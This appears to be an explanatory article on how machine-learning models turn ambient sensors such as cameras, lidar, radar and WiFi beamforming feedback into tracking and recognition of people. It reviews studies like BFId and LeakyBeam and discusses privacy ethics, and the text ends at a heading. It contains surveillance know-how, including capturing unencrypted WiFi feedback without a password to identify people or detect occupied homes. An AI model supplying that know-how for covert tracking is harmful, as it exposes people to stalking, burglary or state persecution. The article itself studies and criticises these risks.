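# How AI turns ambient sensing into tracking of people

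## What ambient sensors record and how models read them

Ambient sensing is the measurement of a place by devices that stay in it. An ambient sensor measures light, sound, heat, radio waves, air or energy use, and is not aimed at any particular person. Cities use these sensors to time traffic lights and map polluted streets, building managers to adjust heating, care homes to detect falls, and ecologists to find out which animals live in a river or a wood.

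People pass through most of these places, and their bodies, voices and habits affect the data. Picking one person out of a heat map or a radio signal used to take a patient specialist. Engineers now train machine-learning models to do it, and these can produce a *track*, a series of sightings that a system attributes to one person, with or without a name. The quality of tracks varies enormously with the sensor and the test, so judging it requires knowing what each device records and how a model processes the signal.

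### The sensors

A **video camera** records light as a grid of coloured dots, many times a second. Traffic departments install cameras to count vehicles and to spot flooding or people in danger. Because cameras also capture faces, their owners usually reassure people by explaining what happens to the images afterwards. For example, under the 2016 operating policies of Array of Things, a network of street sensors in Chicago, a small computer inside each unit analysed the images and then deleted them. The same policies let researchers keep some images and sound recordings in a secure store to calibrate the instruments and improve the software, though the public data never included those images.

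A **thermal camera** measures the heat that surfaces give off, and a **depth camera** measures the distance to each point in view. Both help where ordinary video struggles or where a photograph would be unwelcome. Thermal cameras are already common at road junctions fitted with sensors. The dataset *UrbanIng-V2X* (2025) covers three such junctions, each with five or six thermal cameras. Camera owners tend to think thermal images are anonymous because they are coarse and show no facial detail. In *Review of methods and technologies to detect, count and identify people*, Comai, Stabile and colleagues (2025) excluded visible-light cameras from their survey for privacy reasons but included thermal ones. They acknowledged that thermal images are not entirely anonymous because of the movement patterns they capture.

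How much a coarse heat map reveals depends on the model that processes it. In *TAP3D*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recover the three-dimensional shape of each body in front of one cheap thermal sensor, with 11 volunteers in eight indoor settings. The reconstructed points lay 4.6 centimetres from the true surface on average, and the system tracked a person's position in a room to within about 22 centimetres. The paper classifies thermal arrays, lidar and radar as privacy preserving but not depth cameras, although all of them can yield the outline of a body. The label seems to depend on whether the output looks like a photograph.

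**Lidar** sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Road agencies like it because it works in the dark and measures position directly. It is also used in care homes, where *Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care* (2026) recommends it because it gives detailed information about movement without identifiable images of residents.

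**Millimetre-wave radar** transmits a radio signal of steadily changing frequency and compares the echo with the original. Software uses the comparison to calculate a target's distance, speed and direction (*RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*, 2025). The output is a sparse scatter of points, so owners see little risk in it. But radar also picks up movements as small as a heartbeat, which the systems in *PrivyWave* (2025) register through clothing from three to five metres away.

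A **WiFi network** can act as a sensor without any new hardware, because a body in the path of its radio waves absorbs, reflects and scatters them. Every WiFi packet opens with a fixed pattern, so a receiver can measure how that pattern changed on the way, separately on each of the many frequencies in use. Engineers call the result channel state information. Extracting it takes modified firmware, which exists for only a few devices. Since WiFi 5, however, routers have also been able to steer their transmissions towards each phone or laptop, using a compressed report from the device on how the signal reached it. Devices send these reports, known as beamforming feedback, without encryption, and the router's owner may never have heard of them. Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025), in *BFId*, point out that anyone in range can record the reports with ordinary equipment and no network password.

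Public networks also keep connection logs, which help cities improve coverage and plan for crowds. In *Privacy-Driven Network Data for Smart Cities*, Carvalho, Barata and colleagues (2025) prepared such logs for sharing. The logs included the hardware addresses of people's devices, which count as personal data under EU law.

A **noise monitor** is a microphone whose software reports loudness. The Chicago units carried one, along with a still camera and sensors for air quality, weather, light, vibration and magnetic fields, according to Chicago magazine; the designers had dropped a Bluetooth modem after it caused concern. Argonne National Laboratory, which ran the project with the University of Chicago, planned eight units for the Pilsen neighbourhood to study air quality and asthma. A noise monitor's microphone picks up speech, although its decibel readings contain no words. An **air-quality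 monitor** reports only gases and particles, but Comai and colleagues include a method that counts the people in a room from the carbon dioxide they breathe out.

Most people would be less likely to call the next two methods surveillance. A **smart meter** records a home's electricity use at short intervals, often every 15 or 30 minutes, so that the supplier can bill accurately and grid operators can plan for demand. The supplier has the customer's name but may regard the readings as facts about a building. In **environmental DNA sampling**, ecologists identify nearby species by filtering air or water and sequencing the genetic fragments that living things shed. The filter also collects human DNA, which ecologists surveying fish treat as contamination.

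### One junction, one minute

A street junction might have a video camera, a lidar unit, a public WiFi router and a noise monitor. Bang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFE*, describe a working system that uses the first two at 12 signalised junctions in Chattanooga, Tennessee. It detects pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users to make crossings safer. The sensors sit about five metres up, and a computer in a roadside cabinet combines their output ten times a second. It keeps the raw images and laser scans only in short buffers.

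The remaining data is a stream of rows, one for each object at each instant. Suppose the city keeps those rows, the noise monitor samples sound 16,000 times a second, and connected phones send about ten feedback reports a second, the rate Todt and colleagues achieved after tuning the network traffic for it. One minute of data then looks like this.

| Sensor | Raw signal in one minute | What the city keeps |
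|---|---|---|
| Video camera | 1,800 images of about 2 million pixels each | Up to 600 rows per person: track number, position and size in the image, class, confidence, time |
| Lidar | 600 scans | Up to 600 rows per person: track number, position and size in metres, class, speed, time |
| WiFi router | About 600 feedback reports per connected device | A log of device addresses and connection times; the router has no need to keep the reports |
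| Noise monitor | 960,000 sound samples | 60 loudness values |

*An Integrated Roadside Sensing and Communication Framework for Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026) counts 21,026 sightings of a person in 2,400 images from annotated recordings at three German junctions, or nearly nine people per image. At ten rows a second for each person, one sensor produces more than 5,000 rows about people every minute. The paper also proposes using the stream for longer-term analysis, such as counting near misses at each location.

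None of these rows contains a face or a name, and the track number is short-lived. In the Chattanooga system, it lapses once both sensors have missed the person for five consecutive frames, or half a second, so someone who crosses in the morning and returns in the evening gets two unrelated numbers. This is the city's best reason for believing that it holds nothing about individuals, and it is a fair one as long as nobody compares the contents of the rows or the raw signals. But the rows alone can help identify someone, because the class column separates wheelchair users and scooter riders from other pedestrians, and very few people on a quiet street may fit one of those classes.

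### From signal to embedding

Comparing two sightings takes much the same steps for every sensor. Brkljač and Brkljač (2025), in *Person detection and re-identification in open-world settings of retail stores*, built a compact system that does this on a 61-gram camera. One model finds the people in each image. Another turns each person's part of the image into a list of numbers, and software compares that list with a stored collection of lists called the *gallery*.

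The list of numbers is an *embedding*. It has the same length whatever the length or quality of the recording, so two recordings can be compared. Engineers can choose by hand which numbers to calculate. *OrganicHAR* (2026), for example, calculates summary statistics and gradients of temperature from a thermal grid of only 10 by 10 points. More often now, a neural network learns which numbers to produce.

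Avola, Emam and colleagues (2025), in *WhoFi*, show how the learning works with WiFi. Each of their recordings of a short walk holds 684,000 signal values (three antenna pairs, 114 frequencies, 2,000 packets). The network reduces them to one short vector and scales it to length one. During training it receives batches that contain two recordings of each person, and the training procedure adjusts it so that vectors from the same person move closer together and vectors from different people move apart. Nobody tells the network which traits to use. For two finished vectors *q* and *g*, the similarity is the sum of the products of their entries,

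sim(*q*, *g*) = *q*₁*g*₁ + *q*₂*g*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*g*ₙ,

which equals 1 when the two point in exactly the same direction and falls as they diverge. To search a gallery, the software calculates this value for every stored vector and sorts the results. The output is a ranked list of candidates, as the survey *Evolution of ReID* (2025) describes it for images.

Computer-vision researchers call this task person re-identification, although it doesn't involve names. In privacy research, re-identification means linking nameless data back to a particular person, so *recognition* is the less confusing word here.

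### Known people and strangers

A model can identify people from a signal in two ways, and many impressive accuracy figures come from the easier one, classification. A *classifier* scores each person on a fixed list, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and outputs the person with the largest share. If a stranger walks past, it still outputs somebody on the list. A *matcher* compares embeddings and accepts the best candidate only if the similarity passes a threshold. Otherwise it reports no match or, as in the system that Brkljač and Brkljač built, opens a new entry in the gallery. *Identity-Conditioned Score Fusion for Open-Set Person Re-Identification* (2026) uses the standard terms for the two settings, closed-set and open-set. A public street is open-set because people who are not on any list can walk past.

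Bhatia, Kocheta and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, tested how a classifier that identifies people from WiFi recordings handles strangers. They trained it on 123 people and held back another 31. It identified the 123 correctly 78.7% of the time. When they compared a recording of a known person with one of a stranger, the classifier was more confident about the known person about three times in four, compared with one in two by chance. It could still confidently misidentify a stranger as someone it knew. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that the system is suitable for drawing up a shortlist but should not be used as a covert identity check.

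The matcher that Brkljač and Brkljač tested often gave the same person several identities when shoppers turned or left the scene and came back. The system also mistook certain arrangements of objects in a shop for a person, and then recognised that false person consistently from one frame to the next.

Accuracy means little without the *chance level*, the score expected from guessing. When a system chooses among *N* people who appear equally often, the chance level is 1/*N*. Todt and colleagues list two earlier WiFi systems that both reached 80% accuracy, one on six people and the other on 100. Guessing would score about 17% in the first test and 1% in the second, so the second result is much stronger.

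Accuracy far above chance shows that the recordings differ from person to person, but not whether the difference lies in the body. When Bhatia and colleagues looked at the mistakes on all 154 people, they found that 62% of the wrong answers named someone whose participant number came directly before or after the right one, compared with about 1% expected from random mistakes. Participant numbers have nothing to do with anatomy, so the model may have relied partly on conditions that drifted during the recordings, though the researchers could not rule out other causes. Testing the model on recordings from another day is one way to check whether the difference lies in the body.

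### False matches

A *false match* occurs when a system links a sighting to the wrong person. The National Physical Laboratory (2026), Britain's measurement institute, grades live face recognition by how often the system finds a passer-by who is on the watchlist and how often it returns a candidate for one who is not. Raising the match threshold lowers the rate of wrong candidates but makes the system miss more of the people it should find.

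The size of the gallery matters as much as the threshold. If a single comparison produces a false match with probability *p*, and comparisons are independent, then a stranger checked against *N* entries triggers at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ,

which is close to *Np* when *p* is very small. Take the British Home Office's trial of face recognition at the port of Holyhead in November 2025. Cameras picked up about 7,500 faces, and the system compared them with watchlists of up to 4,868 people. At full watchlist size, a false-match rate of one in a million comparisons would have produced some 36 wrong alerts. There were none, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*, so the true rate was probably well below that. The count of wrong alerts cannot show how many wanted people walked past unnoticed.

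An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. According to the reporter Tom Quinn, when the laboratory tested the software that British police use to search still images against their national database, wrong candidates came up for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. The Home Office has since bought a replacement, and the department's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* reports that the new software has settings that show no significant difference between groups. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests that followed a face recognition error.

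The junction has no watchlist, so a matcher running there would compare each passer-by with everyone who came before that day. For 2,000 pedestrians, that makes about two million comparisons, and a false-match rate of one in 100,000 would produce around 20 wrong links. Each wrong link would combine two people's movements into a single track. The system has no names for these people, so no officer compares photographs and the errors would probably go unnoticed.

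## Detecting, counting, following, recognising and naming

The Chattanooga system gives each pedestrian a number that expires half a second after the sensors lose them. Whether a system like this tracks people depends on what it stores and for how long, but the usual terms are too broad to show that. Comai and colleagues, for example, sort indoor sensing into detection, counting and identification, and use "identification" both for a microphone that picks out one of 20 familiar walkers by their footsteps and for a system that checks who somebody is. It is clearer to separate five functions: detecting, counting, following, recognising and naming.

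| Function | What the system decides | What it must store |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Someone is here now | Nothing after the current reading, except perhaps a reading of the empty room for comparison |
| Counting | How many people are here, or have passed | A running total |
| Following | This sighting continues the one from a moment ago | Each person's last position and speed, and sometimes their recent appearance, until they leave |
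| Recognising | This person was here on an earlier occasion | A description of the person, such as an embedding, that outlasts the visit |
| Naming | This track belongs to a particular, named individual | A link from the track to an *anchor record*, one that already carries an identity, such as a licence plate or door badge |

Following and recognising can use the same arithmetic, and the main difference is how long the software keeps its records. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* (Wojke, Bewley and Paulus, 2017) describes a tracker usually called DeepSORT. For each person in view, it stores eight numbers: the position of a box around the body (two numbers), the box's height and proportions, and how fast each of these is changing. It uses them to predict where the box will be in the next frame. It also keeps the person's last 100 appearance embeddings, each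 128 numbers long, so that someone who walks behind a van can get their old track number back. On a standard set of test videos, the embeddings reduced the times the tracker mistakenly changed somebody's number from 1,423 to 781. The tracker deletes a track after 30 frames without a match, about a second of ordinary video.

If an operator raised that limit from 30 frames to a week, the predicted position would soon be useless, but the embeddings would still be there. The software would start to recognise returning visitors without a new sensor or a newly trained model. It would probably do this badly, since a week brings far more candidates and people change their clothes.

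*Person Re-identification* (Zheng, Yang and Hauptmann, 2016) traces the idea of recognition to the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who wrote in 1961 that to re-identify a thing is to identify it as "the same particular as one encountered on a previous occasion". Two strangers in identical coats are different particulars, however similar their images. The earliest paper Zheng and colleagues know of that uses the term "person re-identification" is from 2005 and has the subtitle "Have I seen this person before?"

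A model can learn to recognise people without anyone intending it. Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo (2025), in *Emergent AI Surveillance*, trained models to find particular objects in video, such as one specific car, after removing every person from the training data. They then tested the models on searches for people, scoring the results by mean average precision, which reaches 100% when every image of the right person ranks above all the others. The best model scored 87.2%, against 89.7% for the same design trained with people included. On two standard collections of low-resolution surveillance images, it scored only about 34% and 26%. Most of the models had started from general-purpose image models, whose earlier training may have included people. One that the researchers trained from scratch still scored 78.4% on the first test, but under 20% on the surveillance images. Search systems of this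 kind can find a person only after the software adds their embedding to the stored index, so the index is the place to check whether a system can recognise people.

### Hard cases

A footfall counter that gives each passer-by a random number for one day can still recognise people during that day. It does so if a woman who walks past at nine and again at five gets the same number both times, because it must have kept some description of her since nine. If she gets two numbers, the device has counted two passages and need not have kept anything about her. When the device does recognise people, wiping the numbers at midnight is not enough. The operator has to delete the descriptions too, and any saved copy of the log still holds a day of her movements under one number.

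Crowd researchers similarly distinguish footfall from flow. *Footfall* is the number of people at one place in a given period. A single camera can measure it without recognising anyone. *Flow* is the number who appear at one place and later at another, and Marzani, van Ede and colleagues (2026) point out in *Head Count* that measuring it requires recognition. Operators used to measure flow using the hardware address that a phone broadcast while it searched for a network, until phones began to randomise that address. Some WiFi counters don't need to follow individuals between places. In *Monitoring Large Crowds With WiFi*, Determe, Azzagnuni and colleagues (2020) counted people from the same broadcasts and checked the totals against a public library's camera-based counter for nine weeks.

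Marzani and colleagues use faces to measure flow. Each camera turns a face into an embedding and then into a string of bits, and deletes the picture. An error-correcting procedure called a *fuzzy extractor* turns slightly different bit strings from the same face into one code. Every five minutes the cameras put the codes into a compact list, encrypt it and send it to a server, which can compare the lists from two places without decrypting them. The client receives only the figure needed to estimate the overlap. In a test on 130 people with 128-bit strings, the extractor reproduced the right code for 95% of them when it tolerated differences in a fifth of the bits, but for only 29% when it tolerated a tenth.

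The cameras in this design recognise people, while the client gets a count. The system can fairly be called a counter only while its parts stay separate, because the cameras encrypt their lists with the client's key, and a client that obtained the stored lists could decrypt them. Marzani and colleagues encrypt the lists because someone might otherwise test whether known individuals are in them.

In the aerial photographs that aircraft took over Baltimore for its police in 2020, each person was a single dot. The dots look alike, so software cannot recognise anyone from them, but it can follow a dot if the photographs are taken often enough. Suppose nobody moves further than a distance *d* between one photograph and the next. If everyone is more than 2*d* apart in the first photograph, the dot nearest to a person's old position in the second must be that person, because everybody else is still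 more than *d* away from that position. For people walking at 1.5 metres per second, this means being more than three metres apart with a photograph every second, or more than 30 metres apart with one every ten seconds, a spacing that is rare in a town centre. Software that also estimates each walker's speed can follow people who are closer together.

If a person appears in an image only as a dot, the track ends when the dot goes under a roof. But if a dot leaves the same front door at 7:40 every morning, an analyst can reasonably guess that it is the same person each time, and may be able to find a name from the address. Analysts can therefore sometimes use place and routine to recognise and name people even when the image shows nothing of their appearance.

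A system that reports "the same person as Tuesday" without giving a name has recognised the person but not named them. Its record of the person is a track with two sightings. If the operator deletes Tuesday's embedding, the system treats the person as a new visitor. If the operator keeps it, one card payment at a known time could link a name to both visits and every later one.

### Five premises

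The argument that benign sensing turns into tracking has five premises:

1. Signals differ between people.
2. The difference lasts from one occasion to the next.
3. Someone can join records from several sensors.
4. One of the joined records carries a name.
5. Someone with access has a reason to do it.

If all five premises hold at a site, people who pass through it are likely to be tracked by name. Each premise needs its own evidence. A laboratory can show that signals differ between people without showing that the difference lasts a week, or that anyone wants to exploit it. Disputes about ambient sensing often remain unresolved because one side is discussing what a model can do and the other what a traffic department would want.

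A sensor can detect and count people whose signals are alike, but it can recognise them from those signals only if the signals differ. Plenty of evidence shows that they do, though much of it comes from small groups. Comai and colleagues review several studies, including one of a microphone system that told 15 people apart by their footsteps with roughly 90% accuracy, and one of a radar that misidentified one of five people about a fifth of the time. As with the aerial dots, tracking can sometimes work without such differences, because position may be enough.

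If the difference does not last, each track covers one visit and the system starts again on the next. Researchers have done much less testing of whether it lasts. Another footstep study in the same review, with people in various kinds of footwear, scored from 33.5% to 97.5%. Todt and colleagues identified 161 people from WiFi feedback with 99.5% accuracy, but each person's training and test recordings came from one visit of up to an hour. Clothing causes a similar problem for cameras. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish short-term recognition, which assumes that people look the same from one camera to the next, from long-term recognition, which must work even when people change clothes. On one of the surveillance datasets, their model scored 33.8% with images of the whole person and 25.6% with the upper clothing alone, so much of its success may have depended on what people were wearing.

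A person's track stops at the edge of one sensor's range unless someone can join the records from different sensors. Matching the signals themselves is difficult. When Todt and colleagues trained their model on one antenna position and tested it on others, accuracy fell below 5%, although guessing would have scored under 1%. But if a camera and a WiFi receiver cover the same doorway and only one person was there at 8:14, the time alone is enough to pair the two records.

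If none of the joined records carries a name, the tracks remain unnamed. European law determines whether they still count as data about an "identifiable" person. The label need not be a legal name at first, and Todt and colleagues suggest using the hardware address of a person's phone. An observer could learn how someone's body affects the signal on days when they carry the phone, then recognise them on a day when they have left it at home to avoid being followed, as campaigners often advise protesters to do.

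Most reassurances assume that no one with access has a reason to track people, and for WiFi they have some force. Felix Morsbach, one of the researchers, concedes in the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's announcement of this research, *The Spy Who Came in from the WiFi* (2025), that intelligence services and criminals currently have easier ways to watch people, such as hacking security cameras or video doorbells. But the person with a reason to track people need not own the device. Todt and colleagues point out that many connected devices are poorly secured, and that an attacker could listen through somebody else's coffee maker.

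If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of holding at a particular site, and those chances were independent, the chance of all five holding there would be about 33% (0.8⁵). This estimate is probably too low where an operator has a strong motive, because they can buy more sensors and collect better training data. Even if the chance were only 1% at each of 1,000 sites, about ten of them would be tracking people by name.

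### Whether unnamed tracking harms anyone

Someone can follow a person from day to day and place to place without learning who it is. Some companies present this as a solution to the privacy problem. Veritone, an American company that sells video analysis to police forces among others, says that its Track tool can uniquely identify a person of interest without using personally identifiable information, and that this keeps its customers within privacy law. According to MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025), Track had 400 customers, including police departments and universities. It searches recorded video by body size, gender, hair, clothing and accessories, and builds a timeline of one person's movements across cameras. The chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, described it as a way to help police find suspects where they are not allowed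 to track faces. The Marshall Project (2025), a news organisation that covers criminal justice, reported that Track escapes most of the relevant laws because it does not use biometric data.

Someone following a person can harm them without knowing their name. Todt and colleagues imagine an oppressive state that records the WiFi signals of people walking past a café on their way to a protest. Later, its militia waits near the café and stops the same people when they are out for an ordinary walk. The militia only needs to match them to the earlier recordings. Less severely, a shop could send a guard to the door whenever a visitor's embedding matches one on its list of unwelcome customers. Names become necessary for acting against people at a distance, such as by refusing them a loan or a visa.

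Hidden tracking also deprives people of the chance to protect themselves. In the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century prison design, inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching, so they had to behave as if one always was. Todt and colleagues call WiFi sensing an "inverse panopticon" because people behave as though no one is observing them while someone is. A protester may avoid a street full of cameras but wouldn't know to avoid a café's router. This harm occurs even if the system never identifies anyone by name, but it depends on secrecy, so a prominent sign would remove part of it.

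*Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004), gives a more general account of what is wrong. She argues that every setting has its own norms about information, so sorting facts into private and public makes little sense. Norms of appropriateness govern which facts belong in a setting. For example, it is appropriate for patients to share details of their physical condition in a medical setting, but not their salary (Zimmer 2005, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*). Norms of distribution govern where the facts may go next. Many people would not mind their doctor sharing their records with another doctor but would object if the doctor sold them to a marketing company (*Privacy*, in the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*). A practice that breaks either sort of norm violates *contextual integrity*. Nissenbaum argues that public surveillance does this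 and is unjust.

Her later work describes a flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information and terms of transfer. At a junction, the subject is a pedestrian, the sender is the city's sensor, the recipient is the traffic signal and the information is the pedestrian's position in the road. The terms are that the signal uses the position immediately and the city discards it. If the city instead keeps the positions, links them across days and passes them to the police, then the recipient, the information and the terms have all changed, even though nobody has learned the pedestrian's name.

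One difficulty is that the theory judges a practice by existing norms, which can change. If sensors in streets recognised people for ten years, pedestrians might come to expect it, and it would no longer break any norm. In *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum presumes in favour of established norms but also asks whether a practice serves the values and purposes of its setting, so a practice isn't acceptable merely because it is old. This test helps more in a hospital, whose purpose is fairly clear, than in a street, which people use for commuting, protesting and meeting lovers.

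Defenders of unnamed tracking argue that nobody in a public place can expect to go unseen. This seems right about small, short-lived systems, but the argument gets weaker as an operator adds places and days. A single door sensor that keeps a record of regular visitors for a week does little that an attentive doorman doesn't. Todt and colleagues compare their attacker to a commuter who recognises the same person on the bus every morning, and few people would say that the commuter is doing anything wrong. But the passenger can see the commuter too, and the commuter rides one bus and forgets most of the faces on it. A city-wide sensor network can compare everyone at every stop and keep the results, and American courts have had to decide whether surveillance on that scale differs in law from a series of glimpses.

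Another defence is that an unnamed track is useless until someone does further work. Jon Gacek, who runs Veritone's public-sector business, told MIT Technology Review that Track is a "culling tool" for finding the important parts of a video more quickly, not a general surveillance tool. On this view, any harm comes from what investigators do afterwards, and the law can regulate that step. Nathan Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, replies that someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter has the same profile day after day, and following that profile across many videos is "pretty equivalent to face recognition". He also expects police to search footage they would previously have ignored, because the tool works without a visible face.

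Gacek's defence is reasonable when a detective has one crime and a few hours of video. It is weaker when the operator can reach the person directly, as the shop with the guard can. Not having a name may even make things worse for someone the software has matched by mistake. A customer barred under her name can ask the shop what it holds about her and dispute it. If the shop holds only an embedding, it can't look her up by name, and to find her record it would have to scan her again with the system that made the error.

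## Recognising people by how they walk

Gait recognition means telling people apart by how they walk and by the shape of their bodies. Few ambient sensors can make out a face, but most people cross a junction or a lobby on foot, so gait is the obvious trait to try. Engineers first used video and now use heat, laser, radar and WiFi data. Many of their systems are almost perfect when the training and test recordings come from the same hour. Researchers in Karlsruhe recently tested people who came back months later, and the results were much worse, especially for WiFi.

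### How a walking body alters a WiFi signal

A router's signal reaches a laptop along many routes at once, some direct and some bouncing off walls, furniture and people. The laptop receives the sum of these copies. When someone walks through the room, the routes that bounce off their body get longer or shorter, and the sum changes.

For one frequency *f* and one pair of antennas, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lend Me Your Beam*, write this sum as

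H(*f*) = Σₗ aₗ e^(−2πi *f* τₗ),

with one term for each route *l*. In each term, aₗ is how much of the signal survives the trip and τₗ is how long the trip takes. The exponential gives the phase, meaning how far through its cycle the wave is when it arrives. Channel state information is the set of these H values for every frequency and every pair of antennas, which the receiver measures afresh with each packet.

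Small movements change the phase a lot because the waves are short, a little under six centimetres in the 5 GHz band. If the router and the laptop are side by side and somebody walks directly away from them at 1.4 metres per second, the route out to the person and back grows by 2.8 metres, or about 50 wavelengths, every second. The phase of the signal on that route therefore goes through about 50 full cycles a second. The trunk moves fairly steadily, but each leg swings forward faster than the trunk and then stops while the foot is on the ground. This adds a spread of faster and slower phase changes that repeats with every stride.

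Software can separate these rates and plot them against time. *XGait* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the strongest and steadiest line in the plot as the trunk and uses it to work out where the person is going. It uses the whole pattern to identify the person, since people differ in build, stride and habits.

Researchers do not yet know exactly how different features of the body affect the signal. Avola and colleagues argue that radio waves interact with bones and organs, and that the resulting distortions act as "a unique signature". But telling the members of a test group apart is not enough to show that each person's signature is unique. Todt and colleagues, whose WiFi results are the best known, write that it remains unclear exactly how gait influences the data they used.

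### Why beamforming feedback is easier to collect

A receiver calculates H so that it can correct errors, and normally the values never leave its network chip. Beamforming feedback does leave the device, which calculates it from H. If H is a table with a row for each receiving antenna and a column for each sending antenna, the device splits it into three factors,

H = U Σ V†,

by a standard operation called singular value decomposition. The factor V describes how the router should combine its antennas so that the signal arrives as strongly as possible. The device compresses V into a set of angles and sends them back as its feedback. Since V comes from H, a person who changes H by walking past will usually change the feedback too.

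Xiao and colleagues cite estimates that only about 6% of devices allow anyone to capture channel state information, while more than 73% of devices with WiFi 5 or a later version transmit the unencrypted feedback.

Feedback also allows more choice in where to put the receiver. Channel state information describes the path between the router and the receiver that records it, so the receiver has to be close to where people walk. Feedback describes the path between the router and each phone, laptop or television on the network, and one receiver anywhere in range can collect the reports from all of them. Walls matter less too, because they weaken and blur a radio measurement but don't change the contents of a digital message that arrives intact.

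Xiao and colleagues used these advantages in an attack called LeakyBeam, which detects from outside whether a home is occupied. Large changes in the feedback indicate that someone is moving. If there are none, the software looks for the faint rhythm of breathing. They tested it for about 49 hours with eight different routers in nine settings. With the receiver 20 metres away, it detected occupants 82.7% of the time and correctly reported an empty home 96.7% of the time. The main risk to a burglar would be the 17% of cases in which the software missed somebody. If a home were empty half the time, about 85% of the "empty" verdicts would be right.

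LeakyBeam detects people but cannot identify them. It needs no training in the target home, because a moving body disturbs the signal in any room. Tracking people's movements is harder and depends more on the room. In tests by Xu and colleagues, WiFi located a walker to within a metre about 90% of the time in an open laboratory, under 75% of the time in a home, and about 45% of the time in a meeting room with a large table in the middle. Their software needed the starting point of each walk as an input.

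### Early accuracy figures

Researchers have tried to recognise people from WiFi since at least 2016. Todt and colleagues compare 24 earlier systems, all of which use channel state information. Their reported accuracies range from 75.7% to 99.7%, but only one was tested on distinguishing more than 50 people. Most recognised people as they walked, but a few did so while people were sitting, standing, typing or moving their lips.

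One of the most elaborate systems is 3D-ID, described in *Person Re-identification in 3D Space* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2023). It estimates the directions from which reflections arrive, uses them to build a three-dimensional model of the body, and compares both body shape and walking pattern. In a test on 28 people, it ranked the right person first 85.3% of the time. *Time-Frequency Analysis of Variable-Length WiFi CSI Signals for Person Re-Identification* (Mao, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reported 98.13% on the same measure, using the team's own recordings.

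Identification is more accurate in small test groups than it would be in a busy building. FreeSense originally identified six people with 88.9% accuracy. When Karlsruhe researchers tested it on six people from their own recordings, its accuracy was between 63% and 92%, depending on where the receiver stood, roughly in line with the original claim. On all 199 people in the recordings, accuracy fell to between 19% and 35%.

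A model can also tell people apart when they are not walking. Bhatia and colleagues used recordings of 154 people who mostly sat, stood or lay still, a metre from each device. Their model picked the right person 78.9% of the time from six seconds of data and 84.9% of the time from a minute. With a minute of data, the right person was among its top five candidates 99.3% of the time. That could mean that WiFi registers something about the body besides gait. But the model's mistakes suggest that recording conditions drifted, which could also explain the result.

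### The BFId study

Before 2025, nobody had published a test of whether beamforming feedback alone could identify people. In November 2024, Todt and colleagues recruited 197 people from a student panel in Karlsruhe to walk back and forth through a room. The participants walked normally, fast, with a backpack, with a crate of bottles and through a turnstile. Receivers in four positions, one of them in the next room, recorded feedback and channel state information at the same time. Technical failures left usable feedback for 161 people and channel state information for 170.

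The researchers wanted to know what an attacker without specialist knowledge could do, so they kept the method simple. They trained a standard recurrent network, a model that reads a sequence one step at a time, on nearly raw data from 80% of each person's normal walks. On the remaining 20%, it identified the right person 99.5% of the time from feedback and 82.4% from channel state information.

The researchers had expected feedback to work less well than channel state information, because it is a compressed version that devices send less often. The compression may have helped by removing noise. Each feedback report in this experiment also contained 740 numbers, compared with 212 for each channel measurement, so it may have captured more detail about the space. The choice of model may explain part of the gap too. LW-WiID, a network that another group designed specifically for channel state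 information, did much better than the simple network on the same channel recordings. It is safer to conclude that an attacker needs less skill to use feedback than that feedback holds more information about identity.

Feedback also held up better on harder tasks. When the network trained on only a fifth of the normal walks, about eight per person, accuracy stayed above 90% with feedback but fell to 28% with channel state information. A network trained only on normal walks could still reliably identify people from feedback when they hurried or carried things. With channel state information, accuracy dropped to 50–60% for people with a backpack or a crate, and to about 10% for people who walked fast or used the turnstile.

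The researchers were suspicious of a result as high as 99.5%, so they checked whether the network had learned to recognise the recording session instead of the person. Each participant came at a different time, so anything particular to that time, such as a moved chair, would have identified them just as well as their gait. The researchers had recorded the empty room for 45 seconds before each participant came in. They gave these recordings to the trained network and counted how often its top two guesses included the person who had just left or was about to enter. This happened 2.34% of the time, about as often as it would with random guessing.

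This check rules out the simplest explanation, that the network recognised the state of the room itself. The network could still have relied on other features of a visit that are absent from an empty room, such as the person's shoes and clothes that day, or effects that arise when a body moves among furniture in a particular arrangement. It had also never trained on an empty room, so its guesses there might have been arbitrary even if it used traces of the session when somebody was walking.

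The study has three other limits. The first is that accuracy falls below 5% when the antenna position changes. The one clear exception was feedback from two positions that differed only in height, where accuracy was above 25%. This may not be much of an obstacle for devices that stay in place, such as a television or a printer, because an attacker can train a separate model for each. But phones and laptops move, and every move creates a new viewpoint.

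An attacker also needs recordings already known to be of the target, such as those from days when the target carries a phone. The network is a classifier, so it matches even strangers to someone in its training data. Todt and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test how well their approach works on people outside that data.

Press coverage mostly left these limits out. Dumé (2025) reported in the Physics World article *Is your WiFi spying on you?* that the researchers could identify individuals with nearly 100% accuracy, regardless of the recording angle. That is correct when the network is trained and tested on the same angle. Many readers will have taken it to mean that the network could learn someone's gait from one side and recognise it from another, which it could not do. The article also quotes Todt as saying that someone who regularly passes a café with WiFi could be identified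 there and "recognized later" by authorities or companies, but the study had not tested recognition on a later day.

### Eight sensors and three visits

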